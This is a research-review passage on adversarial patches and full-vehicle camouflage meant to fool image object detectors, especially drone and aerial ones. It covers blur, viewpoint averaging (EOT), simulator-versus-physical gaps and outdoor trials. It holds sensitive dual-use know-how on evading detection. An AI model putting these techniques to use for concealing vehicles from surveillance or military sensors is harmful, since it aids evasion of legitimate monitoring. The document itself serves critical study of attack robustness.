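Software inside the camera next corrects the colours. Each pixel on a typical sensor records only red, green or blue, and the software fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, which blurs fine coloured detail. It also adjusts the white balance and brightness curve. Manufacturers do this differently, and *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) reports attacks that exploit slight differences between cameras to target one type. A survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), describes an attack of this kind that fooled a classifier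 under one camera's settings but not under others. That attack was meant to be selective, so it doesn't show that ordinary patches are as fragile, but it does mean that knowing the camera as well as the model helps an attacker.

Compression then discards detail that people are unlikely to notice. JPEG does this in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, rounding off the finest variations most heavily. Video formats work similarly and often store colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction, so a red and green checkerboard loses more detail than a black and white one. They also predict each frame from other frames and store only the differences. A parked truck in a steady shot is easy to predict, but a turning one takes more data and may lose more detail if the data rate is fixed. How much this affects printed patches still needs to be measured.

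Mild compression is a poor defence, judging by *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), which tested faint digital perturbations against software that recognises AI-generated pictures. Mild JPEG compression or blur improved the software's performance slightly, but the software still generally misjudged the altered pictures. Heavier compression impaired the software more than it weakened the attack.

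Finally, many systems shrink each frame before the detector processes it. Reducing a frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide reduces a print from 24 pixels across to 8.

Attackers respond to this blurring by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which Wang and colleagues explain cameras are unlikely to capture accurately. In Woo and Lee's digital tests of strips laid around a car, patches without this penalty lowered the detector's confidence by 33%. A moderate penalty increased the reduction to 81%, but a very strong one smoothed the patch almost to a single colour, and the reduction was only 47%.

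### How much of an attack survives

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the destruction rate to measure these losses. It is calculated from pictures that a classifier labels correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed. The rate is the share of these perturbed pictures that the classifier labels correctly after a further change, such as being printed and photographed. If 100 attacks work on the original files and the classifier labels 40 of those pictures correctly once they are printed and photographed, the destruction rate is 40%.

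They printed perturbed pictures on an office printer and photographed them with a phone in ordinary indoor light, using 102 randomly chosen pictures per test. The table gives the destruction rates for perturbations that changed each pixel by at most 6% or 1% of its range.

| Attack | Up to 6% | Up to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 12.5% | 61.1% |
| Many small steps | 40.4% | 71.7% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 72.2% | 82.1% |

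Stronger perturbations survived printing and photography better than weaker ones, and those made with the cruder one-step method survived better than those made with iterative methods. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks depend on subtler adjustments, which the printer and camera are more likely to destroy. A pattern painted on a truck may survive somewhat better, since adversarial prints are much stronger than any of these perturbations.

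However, this measure can overstate how well an attack survives, because it counts any misclassified photograph as a survival, even if poor photo quality caused the error. With the faintest one-step perturbation, 39% of the attacks appeared to survive, but the classifier also mislabelled 34% of the clean photographs.

The team then applied single changes to 1,000 digital pictures, using the 6% limit. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the attacks by the one-step and basic iterative methods, and fewer than 20% of those aimed at the least likely label. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed more attacks, including up to 80–90% of the iterative ones.

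The toy detector described earlier, which reports a truck if its weighted sum is above zero, helps to explain why some changes do so little. Suppose that it has equal numbers of positive and negative weights, and that the patch of 50 black and white pixels has again lowered the truck's sum from 1.0 to −0.25. Four kinds of damage have very different results:

- **Noise.** Random errors of about 0.03 in each pixel typically move the sum by only 0.05, as before. The truck stays hidden.
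- **Haze.** If contrast halves across the whole picture, the truck's own features weaken along with the patch. The sum becomes −0.125, and the truck stays hidden.
- **Faded ink.** If black prints as 0.2 and white as 0.8, the patch lowers the sum by 0.75 instead of 1.25 while the truck's features keep their full strength. The sum is 0.25, and the detector reports the truck.
- **Blur.** If neighbouring black and white pixels merge into grey, the patch loses nearly all its effect, but the truck's broad outline survives. The detector reports the truck again.

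A systematic loss isn't necessarily worse than a random one. It does the most harm when it weakens the pattern more than the object underneath, as muted ink and blur both do. Modest random noise rarely lines up with the pattern closely enough to do that. Strong noise can still overwhelm the pattern, and the finely adjusted perturbations that Kurakin and colleagues tested could tolerate little disruption.

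Printed patches need the same kind of test, with noise, blur and a hue shift applied separately to photographs of one patch. Neither Woo and Lee nor Di and colleagues ran such a test, so the case for noise being the milder problem is based mostly on reasoning like this.

### Blur from movement

A camera gathers light for a fraction of a second, and anything that moves across the picture in that time leaves a smear. The length of the smear in pixels is the object's speed times the exposure time, divided by the ground sample distance (the width of ground each pixel covers). A vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h) moves 3 cm during an exposure of 1/500 s and 25 cm during one of 1/60 s. At 5 cm per pixel, the smears are 0.6 and 5 pixels long.

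The damage depends on how coarse the pattern is. For stripes that run across the direction of travel and repeat every λ pixels, a smear of *L* pixels leaves a fraction |sin(πL/λ)| / (πL/λ) of the original contrast:

| Stripes repeat every | Contrast left at 1/500 s | Contrast left at 1/60 s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels (20 cm) | 96% | 18%, with dark and light swapped |
| 10 pixels (50 cm) | 99% | 64% |
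| 20 pixels (1 m) | Over 99% | 90% |

At an exposure of 1/500 s, the blur hardly matters. At 1/60 s, the finest stripes are almost gone, and their remaining contrast is reversed, so it would work against the attacker in the toy detector. A vehicle 90 pixels long is still easy to make out with a 5-pixel smear. Stripes that run along the direction of travel keep their contrast except at their ends.

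In daylight a camera can easily use a short exposure. At dusk, shortening the exposure from 1/60 s to 1/500 s to reduce motion blur cuts the light by a factor of about eight and makes shot noise nearly three times as large relative to the picture. Filming moving objects in low light therefore means accepting more blur or more noise, though the toy example suggests that noise would damage a pattern less than blur would.

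Motion blur is worst in close-up pictures, unlike the loss of detail, which grows with distance. During the 1/60 s exposure, the vehicle moves 25 cm, which is less than one pixel at 0.3 m per pixel but 25 pixels at 1 cm per pixel. A person walking at 1.5 m/s moves 2.5 cm in that time, which is half a pixel at 5 cm per pixel.

Blur depends on how the target moves relative to the camera's view. If a drone keeps pace with the vehicle, or turns its camera to hold the vehicle in the same part of the frame, most of the blur moves to the background. A drone that follows the 15 m/s vehicle at 14 m/s leaves a smear of a third of a pixel at an exposure of 1/60 s and 5 cm per pixel. A drone flying at 15 m/s past a parked vehicle blurs it as much as if the vehicle were driving, unless the camera compensates. Following a target doesn't prevent blur in parts that move differently from the whole, such as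 a walker's arms and legs.

Many cameras also read the sensor one row at a time, so a moving object appears slightly slanted in the picture. If reading 1,080 rows takes 1/60 s, reading the 90 rows that a vehicle occupies takes about 1.4 ms. A vehicle at 15 m/s moves 2 cm in that time, which is less than half a pixel at 5 cm per pixel. A shift this small disturbs only the finest patterns.

Simulations can miss these effects entirely. The pictures in the decal study have no motion blur because its virtual camera stood still for each frame. The table that Woo and Lee credit to Du and colleagues includes outdoor tests on moving cars, filmed from about 40 m up. In one set of tests, the confidence ratio was 0.34 for the moving car, compared with 0.25 in sun and 0.26 in shade when parked. In the other, it was 0.29 for the moving car, compared with 0.29 in sun and 0.20 in shade when parked. The patches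 were therefore at most slightly weaker on moving cars, but the moving figures combine sun and shade, and Woo and Lee give neither the cars' speed nor the exposure time.

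## Can one pattern be designed to work from many viewpoints?

One pattern can work from many viewpoints, but it usually works less well from each than a pattern made for that view alone. Covering a whole vehicle instead of one panel recovers some of the loss. In driving simulators, recent patterns hide cars from most directions at up to 40 m. They work less well on printed scale models, and some barely affect detectors unlike the one the attacker used.

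### Tilt, hidden sides and obstructions

A flat patch looks largest when it faces the camera. If it turns sideways by an angle θ, its apparent width shrinks to cos θ times its full width while its height stays the same, an effect called foreshortening. The width falls to 89.5% at 26.5 degrees, to half at 60 degrees and to 17% at 80 degrees. Shrinking one of RAND's digital patches to 89.5% was enough to disable it, but that test shrank the patch in both directions. Turning a patch sideways makes vertical stripes look closer together but doesn't change the spacing of horizontal ones.

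The camera's position also determines which surfaces it sees. The table models a car as a box 4.5 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, and shows what share of the car's image each surface fills when the camera is far away.

| Camera position | Roof | One side | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly overhead | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 degrees above the horizon, facing the side | 41% | 59% | 0% |
| 30 degrees above the horizon, facing a front corner | 41% | 42% | 17% |
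| 30 degrees above the horizon, facing the front | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| Ground level, facing the side | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A car with a pattern on only one panel has no protection from directions where that panel is out of sight. The roof stays in view from the air, but as a drone circles the car, the image of the roof turns through 360 degrees, and the pattern has to work at every rotation. Curved panels make this harder because each part tilts by a different amount, which stretches the pattern unevenly.

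Trees, walls and other vehicles can also hide part of a pattern. If the attack depends mostly on one door, a bush in front of that door may defeat it. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) blanked out random blocks of their pattern while computing it, to spread the effect over the whole car. When they left this step out, their success rate in simulation fell by six or seven percentage points across all their test pictures, including those in which nothing blocks the view.

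### One pattern for the average view

The usual way to prepare a pattern for many views is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Hartnett and colleagues tried in a simple form. It comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. To hide an object, the attacker looks for the pattern that gives the lowest detection score on average over all the expected views:

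*p*\* = arg min_*p* E_{*v*∼*V*} [ *s*(*R*(*p*, *v*)) ]

Here *v* is one view: a camera position together with the lighting and anything else that varies. *V* is the distribution of views, which sets which views occur and how often. *R*(*p*, *v*) is the image of the object in that view with pattern *p* on it, and *s* is the detector's confidence that the object is there. E averages this confidence over *V*, and arg min_*p* selects the pattern that minimizes the average.

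The software can't average over every possible view, so at each step it draws a few at random and adjusts the pattern in the direction that helps most across all of them. To do this, it must calculate how each part of the pattern affects each pixel in the picture. Athalye and colleagues point out that this is simple once the pose is fixed, because each pixel is then a weighted mix of points on the pattern plus a constant. The software recalculates the weights for every new pose.

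In their survey, Wang and colleagues call EOT a form of data augmentation, which means training a model on altered copies of its examples. The comparison also suggests that a pattern may fail from views the attacker left out of *V*, just as a model often does badly on conditions missing from its training data.

In the best-known demonstration, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make a classifier label it a rifle. They photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. The attack worked less well on a printed baseball meant to be labelled an espresso. The classifier labelled it an espresso in 59 photographs, gave another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in 10. It labelled both objects correctly every time when they were printed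 without the patterns.

This answered Lu and colleagues' doubt about whether any pattern could work under most viewing conditions, at least for a classifier. The team made 200 patterned objects in simulation. The classifier gave the intended wrong label in 83% of views on average, but the rate varied a lot between objects, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

### The price of generality

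A single pattern has to be a compromise whenever two views require different colours in the same place. Suppose a pattern has four areas, and the attacker can darken or brighten each by one unit. In view A, the detector multiplies the changes by the weights (1, 1, −1, 1) and adds them up. In view B, the areas appear at a different angle, so the weights change to (1, −1, −1, −1).

| Change to the four areas | Change in score, view A | Change in score, view B | Average |
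|---|---|---|---|
| Best for A: (−1, −1, +1, −1) | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Best for B: (−1, +1, +1, +1) | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Shared evenly: (−1, +1, +1, −1) | −2 | −2 | −2 |

An attacker who could repaint the object for each view would lower the score by 4 every time. No single pattern lowers it by more than 2 on average, because the best choice for two of the four areas depends on the view. For any detector and any set of views, one pattern can at best match the average achieved by using a separate best pattern for each view, and it does so only if the same pattern is best for all of them.

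All three patterns in the table have the same average, so they are equally good by EOT's measure, but they would perform very differently in use. If the detector loses the object whenever its score falls by 2, the evenly shared pattern hides it in both views and each of the others hides it in only one. If the score has to fall by 3, the even pattern never works, while each of the others still hides the object in one view. A pattern with a good average can therefore leave the object detectable from some direction, and a camera that moves around the object is likely to reach that direction.

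Limiting the range of views makes the task easier. If view B had the weights (1, 1, −1, −1), it would differ from view A in only one area, and a single pattern could lower the score by 3 on average. Athalye and colleagues found the same tendency in practice: a pattern needs stronger changes to keep working under rotation, shifting and resizing than under rotation of up to 30 degrees alone. By their per-pixel measure, simulated 3D objects also needed changes about a hundred times as large as flat pictures did, though the two tests differed in other ways. The "jack-of-all-trades" patches that Drenkow and colleagues described reflect this compromise between views.

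However, the attacker has to compromise between views only on the surfaces they share. A camera on the left of a car never captures the doors on the right, so the attacker can choose the colours for each side separately. The roof is harder because every aerial view includes it. The attacker has good reason to cover the whole vehicle, since each extra surface adds an area that fewer views share.

### Covering the whole vehicle

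Researchers have worked on full-surface vehicle patterns since at least 2018, when CAMOU repeated one small pattern over a car. Because the rendering software provided no gradient, CAMOU used a neural network to imitate it. *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) used a renderer that did provide one, which allowed the colours for each part of the body to be calculated directly. The FCA pattern covers everything except the glass, tyres and lights.

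They computed the pattern against YOLOv3, an older version of the YOLO detector, and tested it on four other detectors. The 3,000 test pictures came from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and showed the car from various angles and distances. The table gives the share of pictures in which a detector correctly detected the car, averaged over the four detectors. DAS is an earlier method that covers only some of the car's panels.

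| Pattern | Area covered | Car found correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 87% |
| CAMOU | Whole body, one small pattern repeated | 73% |
| DAS | Roof, bonnet and doors | 68% |
| DAS, extended | Whole body | 53% |
| FCA | Whole body | 31% |

Extending DAS from a few panels to the whole body reduced detections by 15 percentage points, the clearest sign here that coverage matters. FCA reduced them by another 22 points with the same coverage, so how the attacker computes the pattern matters at least as much. CAMOU also covered the whole car but did worse than a pattern that covered only part of it.

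Later methods mostly tried to make the simulation more realistic. DTA (2022) used more lifelike rendering, and ACTIVE (2023) projected its pattern onto the car from three directions, which made the pattern less dependent on the shape of one car model. RAUCA (2024) and its successor RAUCA-E2E (2025) also simulated weather.

The newest approach replaces the simulator's car with one reconstructed from photographs by Gaussian splatting. This technique represents an object as many small, soft-edged blobs and adjusts their positions, sizes, colours and transparency until they reproduce the photographs. The software can then draw the object quickly from angles that nobody photographed and calculate how each blob's colour affects the detector.

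Gaussian splatting introduced its own error, because each blob can normally change colour with the viewing direction, as a shiny surface does. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, found that this let their previous method give the car a different pattern for each view. On a computer, this avoids the compromises needed to make one pattern work from many views, but ordinary paint can't change in this way. Their new method separates the surface's colour from the light falling on it, so that all the views have to share one set of colours.

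The same team compared its pattern with eight earlier ones in CARLA, using six kinds of weather, four distances from 5 to 20 m, and camera angles all the way round the car, from ground level to directly overhead. It then stuck several of the patterns on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5 and took about 1,200 photographs of each. The scores are average precision, so a lower score means the car was better hidden.

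| Pattern | Simulated car, average of six detectors | Model car, YOLOv3 only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| FCA | 0.48 | Not reported |
| DTA | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| ACTIVE | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| R-PGA | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The results show steady progress in simulation but less on the model car. There, R-PGA beat ACTIVE, which is three years older, by only 0.04. (The paper reports an improvement of 0.06 because it treats RAUCA-E2E as the best rival.) DTA halved the score in simulation but hardly changed it on the model. The two columns come from different conditions, so printing alone doesn't explain the gap between them. Even so, good results in a simulator don't guarantee good results on a physical object.

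FCA also did far worse here than in its own paper. Against YOLOv3, the detector it was designed to fool, it lowered the score only from 0.53 to 0.50. The wider range of heights and weather may have made it less effective, or Lou and colleagues may not have reproduced it perfectly. Either way, a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the range of views tested.

The test of the model car was also fairly easy. The camera was 20 to 50 cm away, equivalent to 5 to 12 m from a real car, and looked down at only two angles, 30 and 60 degrees. The team also tested the pattern on the same detector they had computed it for. A full-size car is harder to hide, judging by how often YOLOv5 still detected Di and colleagues' wrapped Peugeot.

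### Views that stay difficult

Some camera directions remain difficult whatever the pattern. Lou and colleagues mapped the success of three EOT-based patterns by camera direction and found that they failed from similar directions, which they attribute to the car's shape and its unpainted parts. Liu and colleagues found that most patterns worked against cameras facing the front, rear or roof. Most earlier methods did much worse against low cameras facing the side, partly because more of the unpainted area was in view. If every pattern fails from much the same directions, an observer can look from those directions without knowing which pattern the vehicle carries.

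To strengthen the weak spots, Lou and colleagues keep a running score of how easily the detector finds the car in each view, and practise the difficult views more often. They show that this amounts to replacing the average in EOT with a formula that gives extra weight to high scores:

τ log Σ exp(*s_v* / τ)

Here *s_v* is the detection score in view *v*, and a smaller τ puts more emphasis on the worst views. In the four-area example, with τ set to 1 and the changes in score used for *s_v*, the lopsided patterns (−4 and 0) come to 0.02 and the even pattern (−2 and −2) comes to −1.31. Lower is better for the attacker, so the software now selects the even pattern, whereas the patterns tied under EOT.

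The change helped modestly. Without it, the average score over six detectors in simulation rose from 0.07 to 0.10. Leaving out the separation of colour and light instead raised it to 0.13. These scores are averages over all views, so they don't measure how easy the car still was to detect from the side where the pattern worked worst.

### What practical limits cost

The designers of the patterns described so far assumed that the attacker could print any colour in fine detail over most of the car. In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of stricter limits, using only simulated pictures from above.

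Their measure is the number of originally detected vehicles that the change hides, minus the number it newly exposes, divided by the number originally detected. If a detector found 100 cars, and a pattern hid 75 of them but exposed 5 that the detector had missed, the score would be 70%. The team computed the patterns with a simple renderer, then retested them in Blender, a program that produces much more realistic pictures. The results are averages over three detectors.

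| Limits on the attacker | Simple renderer | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| None, whole surface covered | 96% | 70% |
| Coarse blocks of about 15 cm | 95% | 64% |
| Windows and some other parts left clear | 76% | 44% |
| Coarse blocks, clear windows and a few colours chosen by the software | 68% | 42% |
| Coarse blocks, clear windows and five colours taken from the background | 13% | 45% |
| Random blocks in five background colours | 3% | 20% |
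| Changes of shape only | 90% | 79% |

Using coarse blocks weakens the attack only slightly, as expected at a ground sample distance of 12.5 cm, where the camera can't record much finer detail. Keeping the windows clear weakens it much more, by 20 percentage points with the simple renderer and 26 in Blender. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues consider full coverage suitable only for stationary vehicles because it interferes with driving. This gives a parked vehicle an advantage over a moving one that is unrelated to blur or changing views.

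The effect of restricting the colours is less clear. Limiting the pattern to five background colours ruined it in the simple renderer but made no difference in Blender, where the pattern still hid more than twice as many cars as random blocks did. Without a restriction, the software tends to produce extremely vivid colours, which printers reproduce worst.

In Blender, changing the car's shape worked better than the unrestricted pattern, even though the paper's summary ranks shape below colour. But the altered shapes were absurd as a disguise, because the software could push parts of the body outwards by up to 40% of the car's width, or about 70 cm on a car 1.8 m wide. Combining coarse blocks in five colours with shape changes half as large gave almost the same results, 89% and 78%.

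The test's camera angles favored the attacker. They were never more than 20 degrees from vertical, so the roof's apparent length or width shrank by at most 6%, although the cars pointed in all directions. The detectors had also trained on rendered pictures and were weak on real ones, with average precision between 0.49 and 0.64.

Still, at least in simulation, an attacker can hide a car with a pattern no bigger than the car, whereas RAND estimated that a useful pattern has to be as large as a football field. A car 4.5 m long is 36 pixels long in these pictures, so the pattern is far smaller in the image than RAND's 160-pixel patches.

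### Other detectors and newer models

An attacker rarely knows which detector the other side uses, so the pattern may also have to fool several models. This requires the same compromise as fooling one model from several views. If the weights (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, −1) belonged to two detectors instead of two views, one pattern would still lower the average score by only 2.

Liu and colleagues measured how much models differ by comparing their gradients for the same picture. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 1 if two gradients indicate the same changes and −1 if they indicate opposite ones. It is 0 for the two sets of weights in the example, which agree in two areas and disagree in the other two. Combining similar models adds little, because fooling one largely fools the other, while very different models require conflicting changes to the pattern. The team picked four different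 models, adjusted their gradients so that none dominated the result, and found that adding a fifth made almost no difference.

They tested the pattern in the CARLA driving simulator at distances of 5 to 40 m, from every side and at elevation angles of up to 50 degrees. They then printed it on film for a 1:18 model car. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence fell below 50%.

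| Detectors | Simulated car | 1:18 model car |
|---|---|---|
| The four used to compute the pattern | 77% | 66% |
| Other convolutional networks | 82% | 73% |
| Other vision transformers | 80% | 71% |

Convolutional networks apply small filters across a picture, while vision transformers compare its different parts with one another. The pattern fooled other models of both kinds slightly more often than the four it was made for, perhaps because some of those four were especially hard to fool. Its success rate was about ten percentage points lower on the scale model. The definition of success is generous, however, since a detector set to report objects at 30% confidence would still find some of the cars counted as hidden.

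The same paper offers a rare measurement of the price of generality. The team added a new requirement, that the pattern also fool a segmentation model. That model's overlap with the true outline of the car fell from 71% under a pattern made only against detectors to 38%. In exchange, three detectors recovered slightly, with average precision rising from 0.41 to 0.47, from 0.17 to 0.24 and from 0.22 to 0.29. (The team also swapped one of the detectors used to compute the pattern for the segmentation model, which may account for some of the difference.)

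Patterns made against one old detector transfer less well to larger, newer models. Lou and colleagues tested their pattern in simulation on DINO, a transformer-based detector, and GLIP, which finds objects from written descriptions. The pattern lowered DINO's score from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67, compared with a drop from 0.53 to 0.02 for YOLOv3. DINO and GLIP kept most of their accuracy, although the team says its pattern effectively compromises even the most advanced vision systems.

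Attacking more than one model at once may help. Liu and colleagues computed a pattern against YOLOv3 and a vision transformer, and report a fall from 0.81 to 0.17 on a detector they list as Dino-C. The two teams may have used different versions of DINO, and their test pictures differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. None of the detectors named in these studies dates from 2025 or 2026.

Some driving systems now use vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in words. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked one such model, Dolphins, with a patterned car in CARLA. They designed the pattern to disrupt the model's internal description of the picture instead of its final answer, so that the same pattern would interfere with answers to many different questions. Like the other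 teams, they had the most trouble with low camera angles, and they trained the pattern on those angles more often.

Their pattern succeeded in 54% of tests on average, compared with 18% for FCA and 24% for RAUCA. The average combines 78% for questions about what the car should do next, 56% for predictions and only 28% for questions about what is in the scene, which are the most relevant to hiding. The paper also gives success rates of 78% at 5 m and 56% at 10 m. Both are above the 54% average, so they presumably cover only some of the questions.

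A changed answer can still be correct. Random paint changed the wording of Dolphins' answers considerably, with an average similarity to the originals of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it never caused an error that the team counted as a successful attack. The adversarial pattern lowered the similarity to 0.41. Kong and colleagues say that the attack still works mainly when the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and someone painting a vehicle is unlikely to know an opponent's software that well.

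## How have patterns on real vehicles performed in outdoor trials?

Patterns on full-size vehicles have had mixed results outdoors. In RAND's desert trial, printed patches never hid the vehicle. In an Australian trial, patches on car roofs cut a detector's confidence by 25% to 80%. In a Chinese trial, a full wrap caused the most vulnerable detector to miss the car in 17% of pictures, up from 4%. Only the Australian team reported results for the same patterned cars both parked and driving, and the patches were only slightly less effective on the moving cars.

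Full-size trials are rare. Di and colleagues, who ran the Chinese trial, cite the cost and time needed to wrap a whole vehicle and the difficulty of keeping light and weather constant. Many designers test their patterns on toy vehicles instead. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), for example, tests its pattern on 1:24 models of an Audi E-Tron.

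### A Jeep in the desert

Hartnett and colleagues used a drone to film a Jeep Wrangler driving among cabins, Joshua trees and scrub on a property in Kern County, California. The drone followed the Jeep and recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (122 m). Glare off the bodywork, dust from the wheels and trees that sometimes hid part of the vehicle made conditions hard for both the detector and the attacker. The team printed patches up to 4 feet square on several kinds of paper, then fixed some to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along the route.

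The team attacked four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector. One was trained only on everyday photographs, and the other three had extra training on satellite pictures, aircraft pictures, or drone pictures of a Humvee in the California desert. For each version, the team computed two patches, one 160 pixels wide and the other 320.

The table gives the results for patches the team inserted digitally. Each cell shows mean average precision, as before, followed by mean average recall. Recall measures how many of the real objects the detector finds and how well its boxes fit them, without counting false detections.

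| Extra training | No patch | Random patch, 320 pixels | Adversarial, 160 pixels | Adversarial, 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| Aircraft pictures | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Humvee pictures | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.14 / 0.74 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

The fourth version, without extra training, scored zero for precision even on clean overhead pictures.

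The digital attacks in RAND's later report cut precision to nearly zero on all three models. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a fall in detection rates, but the Humvee model's recall hardly changed. Even on screen, the model still drew boxes around the Humvees about as often as before, and its precision collapsed because the patch produced so many false detections. Recall can include low-confidence boxes, so a strict reporting threshold might have removed some of the boxes around the Humvees.

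The printed patches did much worse. Hartnett and colleagues were "unable to identify a single frame in which the patches worked as intended". When the Jeep had a 4-foot patch on its roof, the detector still labeled the Jeep a truck and reported no false objects on the patch.

The team checked whether a printing mistake was to blame. Close-up phone photographs of the patches produced many false detections, while a photograph of a white wall produced none. Digital patches also worked when the team inserted them into the desert footage. But the printed patches again had no such effect in a phone photograph of the Jeep with several of them attached, so they could fail even without a drone high overhead. The team suspects that differences in scale and lighting were responsible.

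Scale is a plausible explanation. In an image from the example camera used earlier, a 4-foot print is 160 pixels wide at 42 feet but only 17 pixels wide at 400 feet.

### Two accounts of the same trial

Hartnett and colleagues published their paper in June 2022, and RAND's report followed in December. The two descriptions differ, even though the paper's five authors are all among the report's seven.

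Zhang and colleagues report that the patches interfered with the detectors at low altitude. From about 100 feet (30 m), two of the models drew separate boxes around parts of the Jeep, as if it were two objects. Without patches, they drew one box around the whole vehicle from a similar height. Above about 100 feet, the camera no longer recorded the patterns clearly, and the effect disappeared.

The difference may be partly a matter of definition. The patches were meant to create many false detections on their own surface and to suppress real ones nearby, and detecting one Jeep as two vehicles is neither. But it is still an error, which conflicts with Hartnett and colleagues' conclusion that the patches "completely failed to induce errors". Neither account gives the number of frames in which the Jeep was split, or compares the patches with a blank sheet of the same size, which might also have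 divided the roof into two shapes. In both accounts, the detectors still responded to the Jeep.

### How much the desert trial can show

This kind of patch was poorly suited to hiding the vehicle that carried it. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that a working patch would have surrounded the Jeep with false detections, which would also have revealed it. They attached patches to the Jeep because this made it easy to film them against many backgrounds. Patches on the ground suited the method better because they could have drawn attention away from a passing vehicle, but they failed too.

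The attack was also fairly basic. The team trained only one of the eight patches for changes in size and none for changes in angle or brightness, and it tried only one attack method.

The satellite and aircraft models had no training on desert scenes, and none of the three detectors had a "Jeep" category. The satellite model often labelled the Jeep a building. Weak models can be easy to fool, but they also make so many errors without being attacked that it is hard to tell when an attack has worked. Zhang and colleagues say that all three still located the unpatched Jeep in most frames. Hartnett and colleagues defend the choice of detectors by arguing that many real users will have to make do with lightly adapted models.

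Neither publication gives a detection rate for the Jeep with and without printed patches, so the size of any small effect is unknown. The trial is good evidence that patches computed for one set of pictures can fail completely when printed and filmed in another setting, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that even far greater resources would not produce a patch that works in a wide range of conditions, but they call this conjecture.

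### Patches on car roofs and on the ground

Du, Chen and colleagues had more success with a smaller print in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). The outdoor figures that Woo and Lee reprint come from this trial.

The Australian team filmed a side street from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m. The roof patch measured 1.19 by 0.84 m. The team also made strips 3.2 m long to lie on the ground around three sides of a car. The attack targeted a YOLOv3 model retrained on overhead pictures of cars, and the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

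Du and colleagues computed their patches using several hundred photographs of the same two sites, taken from the same heights. They also matched the patch's size in those photographs to its intended size on the car. RAND computed its patches using satellite, aircraft and drone pictures of other places.

The table gives the detector's confidence with the pattern divided by its confidence without it, so a lower figure again means a stronger attack.

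| Site and car | Roof patch, parked in sun | Roof patch, parked in shade | Roof patch, moving | Ground strips, parked in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, grey car | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Street, white car | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Car park, grey car | 0.51 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Car park, white car | 0.75 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Car park, blue car | Not tested | 0.21 | Not tested | Not tested |

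If the detector's confidence in an unpatched car is 0.90 and it reports anything above 0.5, the ratio has to fall below 0.56 to hide the car. With the roof patches, the average ratio was below that threshold for every car except the white one in the car park, though the detector may still have found the other cars in many individual frames.

The detector was less confident about the blue car even before the team added a patch, so the car's low ratio is not clear evidence that shade helps the attacker.

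The site seems to have mattered more. The grey and white cars were parked in sunlight at both sites, yet their ratios were at least twice as high in the car park. The greater height there may explain this, but the camera and the patch also differed. The ranking was reversed in digital tests, where the car-park patch lowered confidence by 88% and the street patch by 71%.

Du and colleagues tested random patterns only digitally. A random roof patch lowered confidence by 29% on the street and 51% in the car park. Printed adversarial patches lowered it by 66% to 80% on the street, far more than the digital random patch, but by only 49% and 25% in the sunny part of the car park. Those two reductions could come from covering part of the roof, and a test with a printed random patch would have shown whether they did.

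In digital tests, the ground strips lowered confidence on the street by 81% and the roof patch by 71%, but outdoors the strips were weaker than the patch. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch works better outdoors because it stays aligned with the car, while the effect of the strips depends on exactly where they lie relative to it. A small placement error or a change of viewpoint can spoil that effect. The strips also protect a car only while it is parked among them. Du and colleagues see this as a convenience, since a driver can park in the pattern without altering the car.

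The team tested weather only digitally, as Woo and Lee did, and got a similar result. Simulated weather reduced the roof patch's effect from 71% to 62% on the street and from 88% to 77% in the car park.

The trial was small and also favoured the attacker. It used three cars and one detector, and the street footage without patches lasts 21 seconds (526 frames). Du and colleagues left out some combinations of light and movement because of the cost and the need for aviation approval.

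### A fully wrapped car

Di and colleagues wrapped nearly all of a Peugeot 307's bodywork instead of just its roof. They parked the car facing north, south, east and west in turn, and photographed it from all around at two distances and from a rooftop about two storeys up. They took 394 pictures in total, some with the wrap and some without. The detectors were standard models with no special training, set to report any detection above 25% confidence.

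The table shows how often each detector missed the car, first without the pattern and then with it. It also includes the team's results from a simulation and a 1:24 scale model.

| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
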